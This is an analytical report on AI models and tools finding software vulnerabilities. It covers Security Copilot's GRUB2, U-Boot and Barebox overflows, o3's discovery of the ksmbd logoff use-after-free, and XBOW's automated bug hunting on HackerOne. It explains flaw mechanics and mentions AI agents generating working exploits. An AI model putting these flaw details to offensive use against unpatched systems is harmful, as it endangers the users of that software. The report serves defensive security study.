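*What Changed Since the Last Campaign*, an update from the FuzzingBrain research team, which uses the same principles, reports 103 submissions to 56 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 70 of them. The team generated 472 harnesses for libraries related to Google's Chromium browser, which led to 30 reports after the team discarded 52 crashes. The team puts its false-positive rate below 5%, but the final rate could be higher because 33 submissions were still awaiting a decision. Some of its finds may also be among Quartet-Fuzz's 40.

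The same team checked 586 harnesses already in OSS-Fuzz and submitted 53 repairs. Fixing one harness exposed a read past the end of a buffer in OpenSSL's code for DES, an old encryption method. The team says the flaw was 25 years old and rates its severity Low. A different approach also found flaws in OpenSSL in 2025. The AI startup Aisle received credit for one that the OpenSSL project rated Moderate, according to GCVE (2025).

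Google has moved on to the fifth step, fixing the vulnerability. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) announced in July 2026 that OSS-Fuzz would pass crashes to CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent that looks for the cause and writes a patch. The service covers memory-safety flaws in C and C++ projects, and Google's engineers review each patch during the trial period. Projects can opt out, and Google withholds patches from those that restrict AI-written code.

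Kilian and Ingram say that OSS-Fuzz has a near-zero rate of false positives, whereas AI agents that scan code often report bugs that aren't real. The rate may be that low in the reports maintainers receive, but Quartet-Fuzz's results show that newly generated harnesses can produce many false alarms before filtering. Automatic patches also need checking, because a plausible patch is not always correct. In an earlier experiment, *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS Fuzz*, an agent produced plausible patches for 61% to 72% of past OSS-Fuzz vulnerabilities.

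## Microsoft Security Copilot and the bootloader flaws

At the end of March 2025, Microsoft announced 20 CVEs in three open-source bootloaders, GRUB2, U-Boot and Barebox, and credited Security Copilot with speeding up the work. Security Copilot is a commercial AI assistant that answers typed prompts from security staff. A Microsoft team picked the code and used the assistant to read it, whereas in the OpenSSL case a model wrote test code and a fuzzer did the searching.

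### Why a flaw in a bootloader matters

A bootloader is the program that loads the operating system when a computer starts. Many Linux computers use GRUB2, while U-Boot and Barebox are common in embedded devices, the small computers inside other equipment. A bootkit is malware that takes over the bootloader and so controls everything that loads afterwards. It can remain after the operating system is reinstalled and, according to Microsoft, even after the hard drive is replaced.

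Secure Boot is the main defence against bootkits. Each program in the starting sequence checks the digital signature of the next one:

1. The firmware, which is the software built into the computer, checks a small program called the shim, which carries a signature from Microsoft.
2. The shim checks GRUB2.
3. GRUB2 checks the operating system.

A valid signature proves that nobody has altered GRUB2, but GRUB2 may still contain bugs. It also has to read unsigned data, such as a disk's filesystem structure, which records where each file is. An attacker who prepares a disk that makes a genuine copy of GRUB2 corrupt its own memory may be able to run code inside this trusted program and bypass the remaining checks.

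Memory errors are also easier to exploit in a bootloader than in an ordinary program. GRUB2 runs before the operating system, so it lacks protections such as randomized memory layouts and a ban on running code stored as data. It is a large C program that reads image formats, fonts, network protocols and many filesystems. Researchers had found serious flaws in it before.

### How the team narrowed the search

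Microsoft's researchers chose the target. They used static analysis tools such as CodeQL, which look for suspicious patterns in source code without running it, and ran the fuzzer AFL++ on GRUB2's emulator. They also reviewed code manually.

Copilot's part of the work began with a broad question:

1. The researchers asked which parts of a bootloader were most likely to contain vulnerabilities. Copilot listed network code, filesystems and cryptographic signatures.
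2. The researchers chose filesystems, because they were already studying the network code and the firmware handles most of the cryptography.
3. They asked Copilot to find every potential security issue in the code for one filesystem and to assess whether an attacker could exploit each one.
4. Copilot listed several, and they asked it for the five most pressing.
5. They checked those five by hand. Three were false positives, one was not exploitable, and one was an integer overflow that deserved more work.

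One useful answer in five is a poor rate if a developer has to read the other four, but a specialist can check five answers quickly. Microsoft didn't publish the length of the first list or the results for other files, so the rate comes from a single example that Microsoft chose.

Microsoft calls the filesystem in this example JFFS2, but the code it then explains belongs to JFS, a different filesystem. JFS is the one with a CVE in GRUB2, so "JFFS2" is probably a mistake.

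### A size that wraps round to zero

The JFS flaw, CVE-2025-0685, is in the code that reads symbolic links. A symbolic link is a file that contains only the path to another file. GRUB2 reads the length of the path from the disk, reserves that much memory plus one byte, and copies the path in.

GRUB2 stores the length as a 64-bit number, which cannot go above 2⁶⁴ − 1. Adding one to that maximum causes an integer overflow, and the result is zero, much as a car's mileage counter rolls over from 999,999 to 000,000. GRUB2 then reserves zero bytes and copies data there anyway, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. Whoever prepared the disk controls both the false length and the data.

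GRUB2 already had functions that add and multiply safely, but many parts of the code did not use them. Microsoft took the existence of these functions as a sign that the developers knew about this kind of mistake.

### The same mistake in other code

The team next carried out variant analysis, the method Big Sleep used on SQLite, by asking Copilot to look for similar patterns in other GRUB2 files. The team then did its own thorough review of GRUB2 in case Copilot had missed any.

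Six of Microsoft's eleven GRUB2 flaws are integer overflows in the size of a memory request. They affect the code for JFS, UFS, SquashFS, ReiserFS and RomFS, and for compressed files on HFS. The other five are more varied:

- The code for UDF, another filesystem, can write past the end of a block while reading from a disk.
- The HFS code copies a disk's name without checking its length.
- The read command, which takes keyboard input, miscounts very long lines.
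- The dump command, which displays memory, still worked when Secure Boot was on.
- A function that compares secret values takes a varying amount of time, which can reveal information about them.

Triggering the overflow in the read command takes more than 2³¹ characters of input, or about two billion. Someone typing ten characters a second would need almost seven years, although a device that emulates a keyboard could be faster.

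The team suspected that other bootloaders had copied GRUB2's filesystem code, so it asked Copilot to find similar code on GitHub. The first results included many modified copies of GRUB2. After refining the search and reviewing the results by hand, the team settled on U-Boot and Barebox. It found four flaws in U-Boot and five in Barebox.

Copying from GRUB2 may explain only part of the overlap. Richard Weinberger of the Austrian company sigma star found other flaws in Barebox's SquashFS code, and in *Multiple Vulnerabilities in Barebox* (2025) he attributes some of them to missing Linux patches, which suggests that the code came from Linux. Programmers can also make the same mistake independently, because adding one byte to a length is the obvious way to leave room for an end marker.

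### How much of the work was Copilot's

The JFS overflow is the only flaw Microsoft clearly attributes to Copilot. Copilot's pattern search probably helped find the five similar overflows in GRUB2, but Microsoft doesn't separate what Copilot found from what the team found in its own review.

Microsoft doesn't say which method found the remaining five GRUB2 flaws. The team concentrated its prompts on the filesystem code, and three of the five flaws are outside it, so CodeQL, the fuzzer or a human reader may well have found those three. Copilot helped the team find the U-Boot and Barebox projects, but Microsoft attributes the flaws in them only to "further investigation".

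Microsoft says Copilot saved about a week of manual review. This is the team's own estimate, and Microsoft sells the product. The company did not say how long the whole project took, so it is unclear how large a share of the time was saved.

Static analysis might have saved some of the same time. The overflows follow a simple pattern in which a program reads a size from the disk, adds to it without a check, and requests that much memory. The team was using CodeQL, which can search for patterns like this, but Microsoft doesn't say whether the tool also flagged these lines.

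Press coverage gave Copilot more credit. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Using AI to Uncover Critical Bootloader Vulnerabilities* reported that the team had used it to pinpoint at least 20 critical vulnerabilities. In Schneier on Security's *AI Vulnerability Finding*, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote "Nothing major here" about the flaws, but was impressed that an AI system could find them at all. Microsoft's account supports a narrower claim, that Copilot helped experts who already had several other ways to find these bugs.

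### Other people were finding the same kind of bug

Other researchers, who did not mention using AI, reported similar flaws at about the same time. The GRUB2 advisory, published by Kiper (2025), in *[SECURITY PATCH 00/73] GRUB2 vulnerabilities*, lists 21 CVEs from three people. It credits nine to Jonathan Bar Or, the Microsoft researcher who signed the company's account, including one shared with B Horn. Horn alone reported five more, and Nils Langius reported seven, including five integer overflows.

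At least one of Microsoft's 20 flaws was either a collision (two parties finding the same flaw independently) or a duplicate. Horn's patch *fs/hfs* (2024), dated May 2024, corrects the copying of the HFS disk name. It now carries two CVE numbers, one that Kiper credits to Horn and one on Microsoft's list. Horn wrote the patch about ten months before Microsoft's announcement.

The U-Boot findings also overlapped with earlier work. *Multiple Vulnerabilities in U-Boot* (Weinberger, 2025) describes six flaws that Weinberger found with his colleague David Gstir, including integer overflows in the SquashFS and ext4 code. U-Boot's developers had fixed them before Bar Or first wrote to the project.

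The combined efforts still left bugs behind. Finding one mistake and searching for similar ones is efficient, but it did not amount to a full audit. *Multiple Integer Overflows in U-Boot Filesystem Handling* (Preißl, 2026) reported four more CVEs a year later, again because U-Boot could reserve too little memory. A later message to U-Boot's mailing list, *security findings in U-Boot network stack, squashfs, and fastboot (follow-up)*, describes a length check that had been missing since 2020 from the SquashFS code, where Microsoft's team had reported three flaws.

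### How serious were the flaws?

Microsoft gave no severity scores. Kiper's advisory gives scores for nine of its eleven GRUB2 flaws, all in the Medium range. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-56737* (2024), on the HFS disk name, and *CVE-2024-56738* (2024), on the comparison function, give scores for the other two.

| Flaws | CVEs | Score out of 10 | Scored by | Access an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
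| GRUB2, six overflows and UDF | 7 | 6.4 | Kiper | High privileges on the machine |
| GRUB2, read command | 1 | 6.1 | Kiper | Physical access |
| GRUB2, dump command | 1 | 4.4 | Kiper | High privileges on the machine |
| GRUB2, HFS disk name | 1 | 8.8 | INCIBE | Not given in the entry |
| GRUB2, comparison function | 1 | 5.3 | INCIBE | Not given in the entry |
| U-Boot | 4 | None from the developers | – | Probably physical access, according to Microsoft |
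| Barebox | 5 | None from the developers | – | Probably physical access, according to Microsoft |

On these figures, ten of the 20 flaws probably require physical access. Most of the GRUB2 flaws instead require high privileges, such as an administrator's. An attacker with those privileges already controls the operating system, but could use a GRUB2 flaw to hide beneath it and survive a reinstallation.

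None of the scores in the table reaches 9.0, where the Critical range begins, so SecurityWeek's "critical" label has little support. As with the curl and OpenSSL flaws, raters disagree. Kiper gave the HFS flaw 6.7 under Horn's CVE number, while INCIBE gave it 8.8 under Microsoft's. OSV's *CVE-2025-0678* (2025) rates the SquashFS flaw in GRUB2 at 7.8, or High, on the assumption that the attack is easy and requires few privileges.

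Red Hat's *CVE-2024-56737* rates the HFS flaw Moderate but says it does not affect Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7, 8 and 9, because the company does not build the HFS module for them. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-0678*, the SquashFS flaw does not affect the company's supported products either.

### What the maintainers wrote

GRUB2's maintainers published their fixes on 18 February 2025, six weeks before Microsoft's announcement. Kiper attributed the discovery of the flaws to "a pro-active hardening effort" and described the most severe ones as potentially exploitable. The advisory does not mention AI. The maintainers also changed GRUB2 to disable many of its filesystems when Secure Boot is on, which protects users from undiscovered bugs in that code as well as those in the advisory.

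Repairing GRUB2 does not fully solve the problem, because an attacker can install an older copy that still has a valid signature. Computers therefore need a way to reject old versions, such as dbx, a list of forbidden software that the firmware checks, or SBAT, a version-tracking system that the shim uses. Microsoft wrote that the maintainers were updating SBAT and working with manufacturers on dbx, but Kiper's advisory rules out dbx for these flaws and relies on SBAT alone. On the day of the advisory, Setje-Eilers (2025), in *GRUB CVE disclosures*, promised only that a new shim with the updated SBAT data would follow "in the near future".

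The February advisory leaves out the comparison function. As late as September 2025, Burton (2025), in *[2/2] grub2*, submitted a fix for that function to the Yocto Project, which provides tools for building Linux systems for devices.

Bar Or asked how to privately report four security flaws in U-Boot, and Rini (2025), in *Security vulnerabilities report to Das-U-Boot*, told him to post them to the project's public mailing list. In his report, Bar Or explained the faulty calculations and said he believed these overflows were exploitable, though not all overflows of this kind are. The report did not mention Copilot. Rini replied that the flaws "seem valid". Gao (2025), who maintains the code for EROFS, one of the affected filesystems, called its flaw "a corner case" and promised a fix. By 25 February, Rini had merged all the patches he knew of.

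When Bar Or asked for an official channel for security reports, Hauer (2025), in *Reporting security issues preferred method?*, admitted that Barebox had none. Nine days later, Hauer (2025), in *[PATCH 0/5] Filesystem memory corruption fixes*, published fixes for all five flaws. He explained that adding a constant to a size an attacker controls can produce a buffer of zero bytes. Hauer (2025), in *[PATCH 1/5] CVE-2025-26722*, describes how the SquashFS code reads part of a 64-bit size as a signed 32-bit number, which can turn it into −1, so that adding one gives zero.

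Hauer also questioned how much the flaws mattered for Secure Boot. He advised users not to rely on Barebox's filesystems in a secure boot sequence, even after the fixes, and to load signed images directly from the disk instead. He conceded that the project had only recently documented this advice.

Bar Or then asked whether Microsoft could disclose the flaws publicly on 19 March. Hauer pointed out that the patches were on a public list, so the flaws were already disclosed. His colleague Fatoum (2025), in *[PATCH 0/5] Filesystem memory corruption fixes* partly disagreed. He thought that most users would hear of a flaw only when their security tools matched its CVE record to their version of Barebox. In early March, the record he checked still had no description.

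## OpenAI's o3 and the Linux ksmbd flaw

Microsoft's account makes it hard to isolate what Copilot did. The model's role is clearer in an experiment that the security researcher Sean Heelan ran in spring 2025 and described in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025). He gave source code and a prompt to o3, a language model from OpenAI, and read the answers. The model had no tools or scaffold and could not run the code. Heelan also published his run counts, which the reports on the SQLite and bootloader flaws left out.

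His target was ksmbd, a file server in the Linux kernel that uses SMB, the Windows file-sharing protocol. Samba, the traditional alternative, runs as an ordinary program outside the kernel. The kernel controls the whole machine, so a memory error in ksmbd can do more damage than one in an ordinary program, and a client on the network may be able to trigger it.

### One session, two connections

When someone logs in, ksmbd creates a session. The session holds a pointer, sess->user, to a separate block of memory describing the user. SMB 3 lets a client attach, or bind, a second connection to the same session, and the kernel can handle requests from both connections at once in separate threads.

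CVE-2025-37899 arises when a client logs off on one connection while the other is still busy:

1. Thread A starts a request on the second connection, such as writing to a file. It registers that it is using the session, but not that it is using the user record.
2. Thread B receives a logoff on the first connection. It waits for other requests on that connection to finish, but not for requests on the second one.
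3. Thread B frees the user record and then clears the pointer to it.
4. Thread A follows the pointer, for example to check whether the user is a guest.

If thread A reads the pointer before thread B clears it, the result is a use-after-free. If A reads it afterwards, the result is a null-pointer dereference, which probably only causes a crash.

Programmers often prevent this with a reference count, a tally of the threads using an object, and free the object only when the tally reaches zero. ksmbd kept such a count for the session but not for the user record. The patch *ksmbd* (Heelan, 2025) removed the four lines that freed the record at logoff. Namjae Jeon, who maintains ksmbd, approved the change, and it entered the code on 25 April 2025.

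### A test with a known answer

Heelan came across the logoff flaw by accident. He had found several bugs while auditing ksmbd by hand and wanted to see whether o3 could find one of them.

He chose CVE-2025-37778, a use-after-free in the code for Kerberos, a system for proving identity on a network. When a client logged in again on a valid session, ksmbd freed the old user record and called a function to provide a new one. That function could return without doing so, leaving a pointer to the freed memory that later code would use.

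To find the flaw, someone reading the code has to work out how a session gets into the right state, notice that the function can fail to replace the record, and realise that other code uses the record afterwards. Heelan thought he could explain it to a colleague in ten minutes.

Heelan wanted to select the code by a rule that an automatic system could follow. He took the handler for the "session setup" command and the functions it calls, down to three levels of calls, and added the code that reads requests from the network and closes connections. This came to about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. But he chose three levels because that was the depth needed to include all the code relevant to the flaw, and someone searching for an unknown flaw would not know that depth.

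In the prompt, Heelan described ksmbd and its threat model (what an attacker could do) and asked for use-after-free bugs. He also told the model, in *system_prompt_uafs.prompt*, to trace each path step by step, to check how an attacker could satisfy every condition along it, and to report nothing rather than a false bug. He had not tested whether these instructions helped, and he compared writing them to "saying a prayer".

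Heelan ran the same query 100 times. o3 found the Kerberos flaw in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66, and he counted another 28 reports as false positives. Those figures add up to 102, which Heelan does not explain. He counts false positives by report and the other outcomes by run, so one or two runs with more than one report would account for the difference. He may also have miscounted.

On the same code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none, compared with 8 for o3. Heelan saw a two- to threefold improvement from Sonnet 3.7 to o3, but the counts are small. If those two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in five. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday* suspected that Heelan had run Claude without giving it separate space to reason before it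 answered.

### The new flaw

Heelan then made the task harder by giving o3 the handlers for all the SMB commands at once. With the supporting code, this came to about 12,000 lines, or 100,000 tokens. If that worked, a future tool could pass whole files to the model.

In another 100 runs, o3 found the Kerberos flaw once. While reading the other outputs, Heelan found a report of the logoff handler flaw, which he had not known about. The report correctly explained that the user record had no reference count and that the logoff code waited only for its own connection.

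Heelan did not say how many of the 100 runs reported the logoff flaw. Willison's widely read summary, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, mistakenly gives the rate for the Kerberos flaw, 1 in 100. Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50, without a breakdown. The smaller experiment produced 3.5 false reports for each correct one.

### What repeated runs cost

These rates give an estimate of how many runs a similar search would need. If each run independently has the same chance p of finding a flaw, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 90% chance of at least one hit, that chance must be 0.1 or less, so n must be at least ln 0.1 / ln(1 − p).

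| Code in the prompt | Model | Hits on the Kerberos flaw in 100 runs | Runs for a 90% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,300 lines | o3 | 8 | 28 |
| 3,300 lines | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3 | 76 |
| 3,300 lines | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | No estimate possible |
| 12,000 lines | o3 | 1 | 230 |

The time needed to check the reports matters more than the number of runs. At the rates of the smaller experiment, 28 runs would produce about eight false reports, which a specialist could check in an afternoon. At 12,000 lines, 230 runs would produce about two correct reports of the Kerberos flaw and, if Heelan's ratio of 1 correct report to 50 false ones holds, about 115 false reports. Dismissing those would take almost 29 hours at 15 minutes each.

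The figure of 230 runs is very uncertain because it rests on one success in 100 runs. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03% to 5%, which would put the figure anywhere from about 9,000 runs to about 40.

Smaller slices seem to use less input overall. If ksmbd had ten handlers, each needing a slice as long as the one for session setup, running o3 28 times on each would take 280 runs and about 7.6 million tokens of input, compared with 23 million for 230 runs on the larger file. But a slice can also leave out the code that makes a bug possible. The logoff flaw involves two handlers, since one command frees the record while another uses it.

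The calculation also assumes that the searcher knows the hit rate. Heelan could measure it only because he already knew about the Kerberos flaw. Someone who runs a model 230 times on unfamiliar code and finds nothing can't conclude that the code is safe, because its flaws may be much harder to find than the Kerberos one.

### What Heelan contributed

Heelan made five choices that narrowed the search:

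- He picked ksmbd, which he already knew well.
- He selected the code that went into each prompt.
- He named the class of bug. Without that hint, o3 might have spent its answers on other kinds of mistake.
- He described the threat model, so o3 did not have to guess which inputs an attacker controls.
- He read the reports and recognised the correct one.

The last of these took expertise. Heelan had already reported a flaw in which one connection could free a session while another was joining it, which Jeon (2025) repaired in *ksmbd* on 1 April. Heelan therefore knew that two connections could share a session, which the logoff report depends on. A reader without that background might have dismissed the report along with the false ones.

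The logoff code was also a known weak spot. In an earlier patch titled *ksmbd*, Jeon dealt with a race between logoff and closing a file on several connections, and wrote that ksmbd should wait for the requests on all of them. Jeon fixed another use-after-free at logoff by adding a lock and a reference count for the session. Both bugs were reported through the Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's vulnerability-reporting programme. Heelan did not give o3 this history, and o3 still found a case that the earlier fixes had missed. But anyone who had read the patches would have had good reason to look at the same function.

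### A repair that was not enough

The experiment also exposed a mistake in Heelan's own fix for the Kerberos flaw, which cleared the pointer immediately after ksmbd freed the user record. This patch, Heelan (2025), *ksmbd*, entered the kernel on 15 April.

When Heelan read o3's report, he saw that his own repair was not enough. The logoff code already cleared the pointer in the same way and was still vulnerable, because another thread could use the record in the short interval between freeing it and clearing the pointer. He had exploited session binding in an earlier ksmbd bug but had not thought of it here.

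Heelan then reread o3's reports on the Kerberos flaw. Some proposed the same inadequate repair, while others pointed out that session binding would defeat it. He concluded that he would, in theory, have done a better job with o3 than without it, but that with so many false reports he might not have read each one carefully enough to notice the warning.

Heelan's replacement patch for *ksmbd* instead makes it keep the existing user record when a client logs in again and check that the new login belongs to the same user. If it does not, ksmbd refuses the login. This gap received its own number, CVE-2025-37924. Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator, accepted the repairs for both flaws together in *Merge tag 'v6.15-rc4-ksmbd-server-fixes' of git://git.samba.org/ksmbd*.

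*VulInstruct* (2025) describes a method for teaching language models to detect vulnerabilities by deriving general rules from past fixes. One of its examples uses Heelan's first patch to derive the rule that code should clear a pointer immediately after freeing what it points to, a rule the vulnerable logoff code already followed.

### How serious were the flaws?

Heelan described the logoff flaw as remote, since a client reaches ksmbd over a network. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025), from Croatia's computer emergency team, rates it 7.8 out of 10, or High, but assumes that the attacker already has local access. Oracle's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025) gives it a preliminary 4.7, assuming a difficult local attack that can only crash the system. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-37899*, which collects Linux distributors' ratings, lists the flaw as unimportant for Debian, low for Red Hat, moderate for SUSE and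 high for Ubuntu. SUSE considers none of its products affected.

Raters disagreed even more about the severity of the gap in the Kerberos fix. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-37924* (2025) rates it 9.8 (Critical), while Red Hat's *CVE-2025-37924 kernel* (2025) rates it Low. As with the OpenSSL flaw, a CVSS base score does not reflect how many machines are exposed.

The logoff flaw was verified by Heelan's reading of the code and Jeon's approval of the patch. In his account, Heelan does not mention a crash test or an attack that confirmed it. He also did not try a fuzzer on the same code, so the experiment does not compare o3 with simpler tools.

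As with SQLite on Android, the fix spread slowly. Kalashnikov and Heelan report in *ksmbd* that a version of the patch for the kernel's older 6.6 branch appeared only in late November 2025, seven months after the original.

### Luck or skill?

Heelan concluded that o3 would not replace expert researchers but could make them "significantly more efficient and effective". He thought it had a reasonable chance of solving, or helping to solve, any problem that fits into fewer than 10,000 lines of code. The upper end of that range may be optimistic, since o3's hit rate in his own experiment fell from 8% with 3,300 lines to 1% with 12,000.

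On the forum Lobsters, in ohrv's thread *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the user grayhatter objected to using the word "find" for success rates of 8% and 1%. Another user, river, compared the exercise to adjusting a prompt until a model gives the answer you already know. That comparison partly fits the Kerberos test, because Heelan knew the answer and chose the code accordingly, but it doesn't fit the logoff flaw, which he did not know about.

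Ryan, a commenter on Heelan's site, argued that language models only predict text and do not reason about code. He was not surprised by the discovery of the new flaw because it closely resembles the one Heelan was testing for. Heelan replied that he was making no claim about whether models think. He prefers to treat a model like a fuzzer, as a source of samples from a distribution, and said it does not matter that 99% of the samples are nonsense if something can verify them.

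The resemblance between the two flaws weakens the result. Both involve freeing the same user record, and the prompt asked for this kind of bug, so only a limited number of places in the code could have fitted. A model that always claimed that another thread might still be using a freed record would sometimes be right. But the logoff report gave a specific and correct reason, that the code waited for only one of the connections, which is hard to put down to luck alone. Running the same prompt on the repaired code would help settle the question by showing how often o3 reports a logoff flaw when there is none.

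Heelan's comparison with fuzzing is also imperfect, because a fuzzer detects crashes automatically, while Heelan had to check o3's reports himself. In the Hacker News discussion, the user moyix suggested letting an agent send requests to ksmbd until KASAN, the kernel's counterpart to AddressSanitizer, reported an error. This would remove many false reports. It works less well for flaws that depend on timing, because KASAN reports an error only if the two threads happen to run in an order that triggers the flaw during the test.

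### Repeats with newer models

Heelan's published rates come from tests of now-old models on a single flaw. He planned to test newer models and to report o3's results on his other ksmbd bugs. His best-known later experiment, described in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, tested whether models could write exploits. An agent he built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. He then asked agents using Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write exploits for it. They produced more than 40 across six scenarios, and a program checked whether each one worked.

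In 2025 Heelan had expected models to assist experts, but this changed his view of how far automation would go. By 2026 he thought a group's ability to develop attacks would soon be limited by how many tokens it could process, not how many hackers it employed. He conceded that QuickJS is far simpler than the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox. He also urged AI companies to publish how many tokens they use on real targets such as the Linux kernel and how many exploits result, even if there are none.

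Other groups have repeated the comparison between small and large slices of code. *Needles and haystacks*, by Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, tested models on a known flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Given the full file, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the right function in 7 of 8 runs, but only after first naming a wrong one. GPT-5.4 identified it in 2 of 8. Given only the faulty function, both models and Google's Gemini identified the bug. Newer models have higher hit rates than o3, but they still do much better when given less code, and someone has to know which code to give them.

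Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw in 3 of 3 runs when the company split the code into chunks. Vidoc, also a vendor, considers checking and ranking the outputs the hard part. Three runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the models no longer need dozens of attempts on every flaw. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini also found that models from six to eight months earlier could find only a small fraction of the Linux kernel bugs that Opus 4.6 did.

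ksmbd has continued to yield flaws. *Getting LLMs drunk to find remote Linux kernel OOB writes* describes two out-of-bounds writes that a small modified model found in 2026 after a couple of days of searching, with a separate program checking its claims. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex found the same two much faster in the same scaffold.

Another find involves the same weakness that o3 reported. Heelan's 2025 patch had protected one object but had not changed how logoff waits. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-14WRNADB* (2026) describes how logoff still waited only for requests on its own connection, so it could free a shared folder's settings while a second connection was using them. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found the flaw by reading the code, and nobody had reproduced it in a running kernel when Anthropic published the entry. Anthropic reported the flaw on 5 March 2026, and the kernel developers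 accepted a fix 13 days later.

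## XBOW on the HackerOne leaderboard

Heelan had to judge o3's reports by reading them. The startup XBOW built automatic checkers to do much of that work. It tried its system on live websites without seeing their source code. The owners had invited outsiders to test these sites through HackerOne, the platform curl used for private reports. In June 2025 XBOW announced that its system had reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard.

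Oege de Moor, who had run a research group at the code-hosting company GitHub, founded XBOW in January 2024. Its product, also called XBOW, is an automated penetration tester, a program that attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

### How HackerOne turns reports into points

A bug bounty is a reward that an organisation pays to outsiders who report flaws in its software or websites. Each bounty programme publishes rules and a scope, which lists what people may test. Some organisations instead run a vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP), which accepts reports but usually pays nothing.

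HackerOne converts the owners' decisions into points, which it calls reputation. A new profile starts with 100. The current rules, in HackerOne's *Reputation*, include these changes:

| What happens to a report | Points |
|---|---|
| The owner accepts it (triaged) or fixes the flaw (resolved) | +7 |
| It duplicates an earlier private report, and the owner later fixes the flaw | +2 |
| The owner finds it informative but sees no need to act | 0 |
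| The researcher withdraws it as not applicable | 0 |
| The owner closes it as not applicable | −5 |
| The owner marks it as spam | −10 |
| The owner pays a bounty | A further +10 to +50 |

The points for a bounty depend on how it compares with the programme's average payment, so a reward that is large for a small company earns as many points as one that is large for a bank.

HackerOne's reputation system favours volume. Someone with 200 accepted reports and no bounties gains 1,400 points, while someone with 20 accepted reports that all earn top bounties gains 1,140, or 7 + 50 for each report. The company's *Expanding Reputation* acknowledges that the points sometimes hid quality behind quantity, so it added two averages. According to its *Signal & Impact*, Signal is the average reputation per report, from −10 to 7, and Impact is the average reputation per bounty, from 0 to 50.

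Signal excludes duplicates, informative reports and reports the researcher withdrew, so a team can score well even if half of its reports were of no use to the owners. None of these measures accounts for the number of attempts behind a find or their cost.

XBOW ranked first in reputation among US competitors. According to HackerOne's *Leaderboards*, a country's list includes only people who have chosen to appear on it. The ranking apparently covered the second quarter of 2025, since XBOW said it had no backlog of reports from earlier quarters to help it. TechSpot reported that XBOW's score was nearly 25% above the closest human's. In *XBOW on HackerOne* (2025), Nico Waisman, XBOW's head of security, claimed first place worldwide for the same quarter.

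### Choosing targets

XBOW's team had tested the system on security puzzles, on 104 practice scenarios of its own, and on open-source web applications, where the system could read the code. On HackerOne, it had to work without access to the code. In *Welcome, Hackbots*, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins wrote that by February 2025 XBOW ranked 11th in the US, with 65 reports since September. "Hackbot" is his term for an AI system that looks for flaws.

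HackerOne's programmes covered hundreds of thousands of possible targets, far more than a startup could afford to test. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes how the company narrowed them down:

1. Language models read the programmes' scopes and rules, and people corrected the results. This did not always work, and one programme removed XBOW because it banned automatic scanners.
2. The company expanded the list by looking for subdomains, the separate sites under one web address.
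3. A scoring system ranked the sites by signs such as the technology they used, whether they had login forms and how many pages the system could reach.
4. Software grouped similar sites, because a large company may run dozens of test copies of the same one, and a flaw in one copy is probably in the others.

XBOW did the grouping with SimHash, which reduces a page's content to a short fingerprint. Similar pages get similar fingerprints, so a program can recognise near-copies, whereas an ordinary fingerprint changes completely if one word changes. XBOW also compared screenshots to find sites that looked alike.

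The system then attacked the chosen sites. De Moor told CyberScoop, in *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, that each task had a time budget, and that if a task took more than 100 attempts, engineers saw it as a sign they needed to adjust the system. XBOW did not publish the total number of attempts.

### A checker for each type of flaw

AddressSanitizer catches memory errors, but most website flaws are of other kinds. XBOW therefore wrote what it calls validators, automatic checks suited to the type of flaw.

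Cross-site scripting, for example, is a flaw that lets an attacker insert code into a website that then runs in another visitor's browser, where it might steal the visitor's login. To confirm the flaw, XBOW's validator opens the page in a browser controlled by a program and checks whether the inserted code ran. This can catch cases where a language model misreads the page and wrongly claims success.

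XBOW says some validators use a language model and others are fixed programs. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who works on XBOW, emphasized fixed tests and said there were "good reasons not to trust language models" that report a vulnerability, according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. De Moor said the false-positive rate was between 0 and 10%, depending on the type of flaw. Reliance on a language model's judgement might explain some of that variation, but the company has not said which types depend on it.

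Some flaws are hard to turn into a test. If an online shop lets a customer claim the same refund twice, nothing crashes and no foreign code runs, so a checker would have to know the shop's refund rules. Prins told CyberScoop that such loopholes are very hard for an AI to find because they depend on what the application is for.

### What the owners decided

By its own count, XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports. Their status in June 2025 was as follows:

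| Status | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged, mostly in VDPs | 303 |
| New | 33 |
| Pending review | 125 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable, mostly withdrawn by XBOW | 36 |

These add up to 1,044, so the list leaves out about 16 reports.

On a generous count, owners accepted 433 of 886 XBOW reports (49%). This treats triaged and resolved reports as accepted and leaves undecided ones out of the total. On a strict count, which includes every submission but counts only repaired flaws as successes, 130 of about 1,060 succeeded (12%). The strict count understates XBOW's success, because owners can take months to repair a flaw they have accepted.

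Most duplicates presumably described real flaws that someone else had reported first. Counting them with the accepted reports raises the share to 72% of decided reports, which may be a fairer measure of how well the system recognises a flaw. But the owners gained little from the duplicates and still had to read them.

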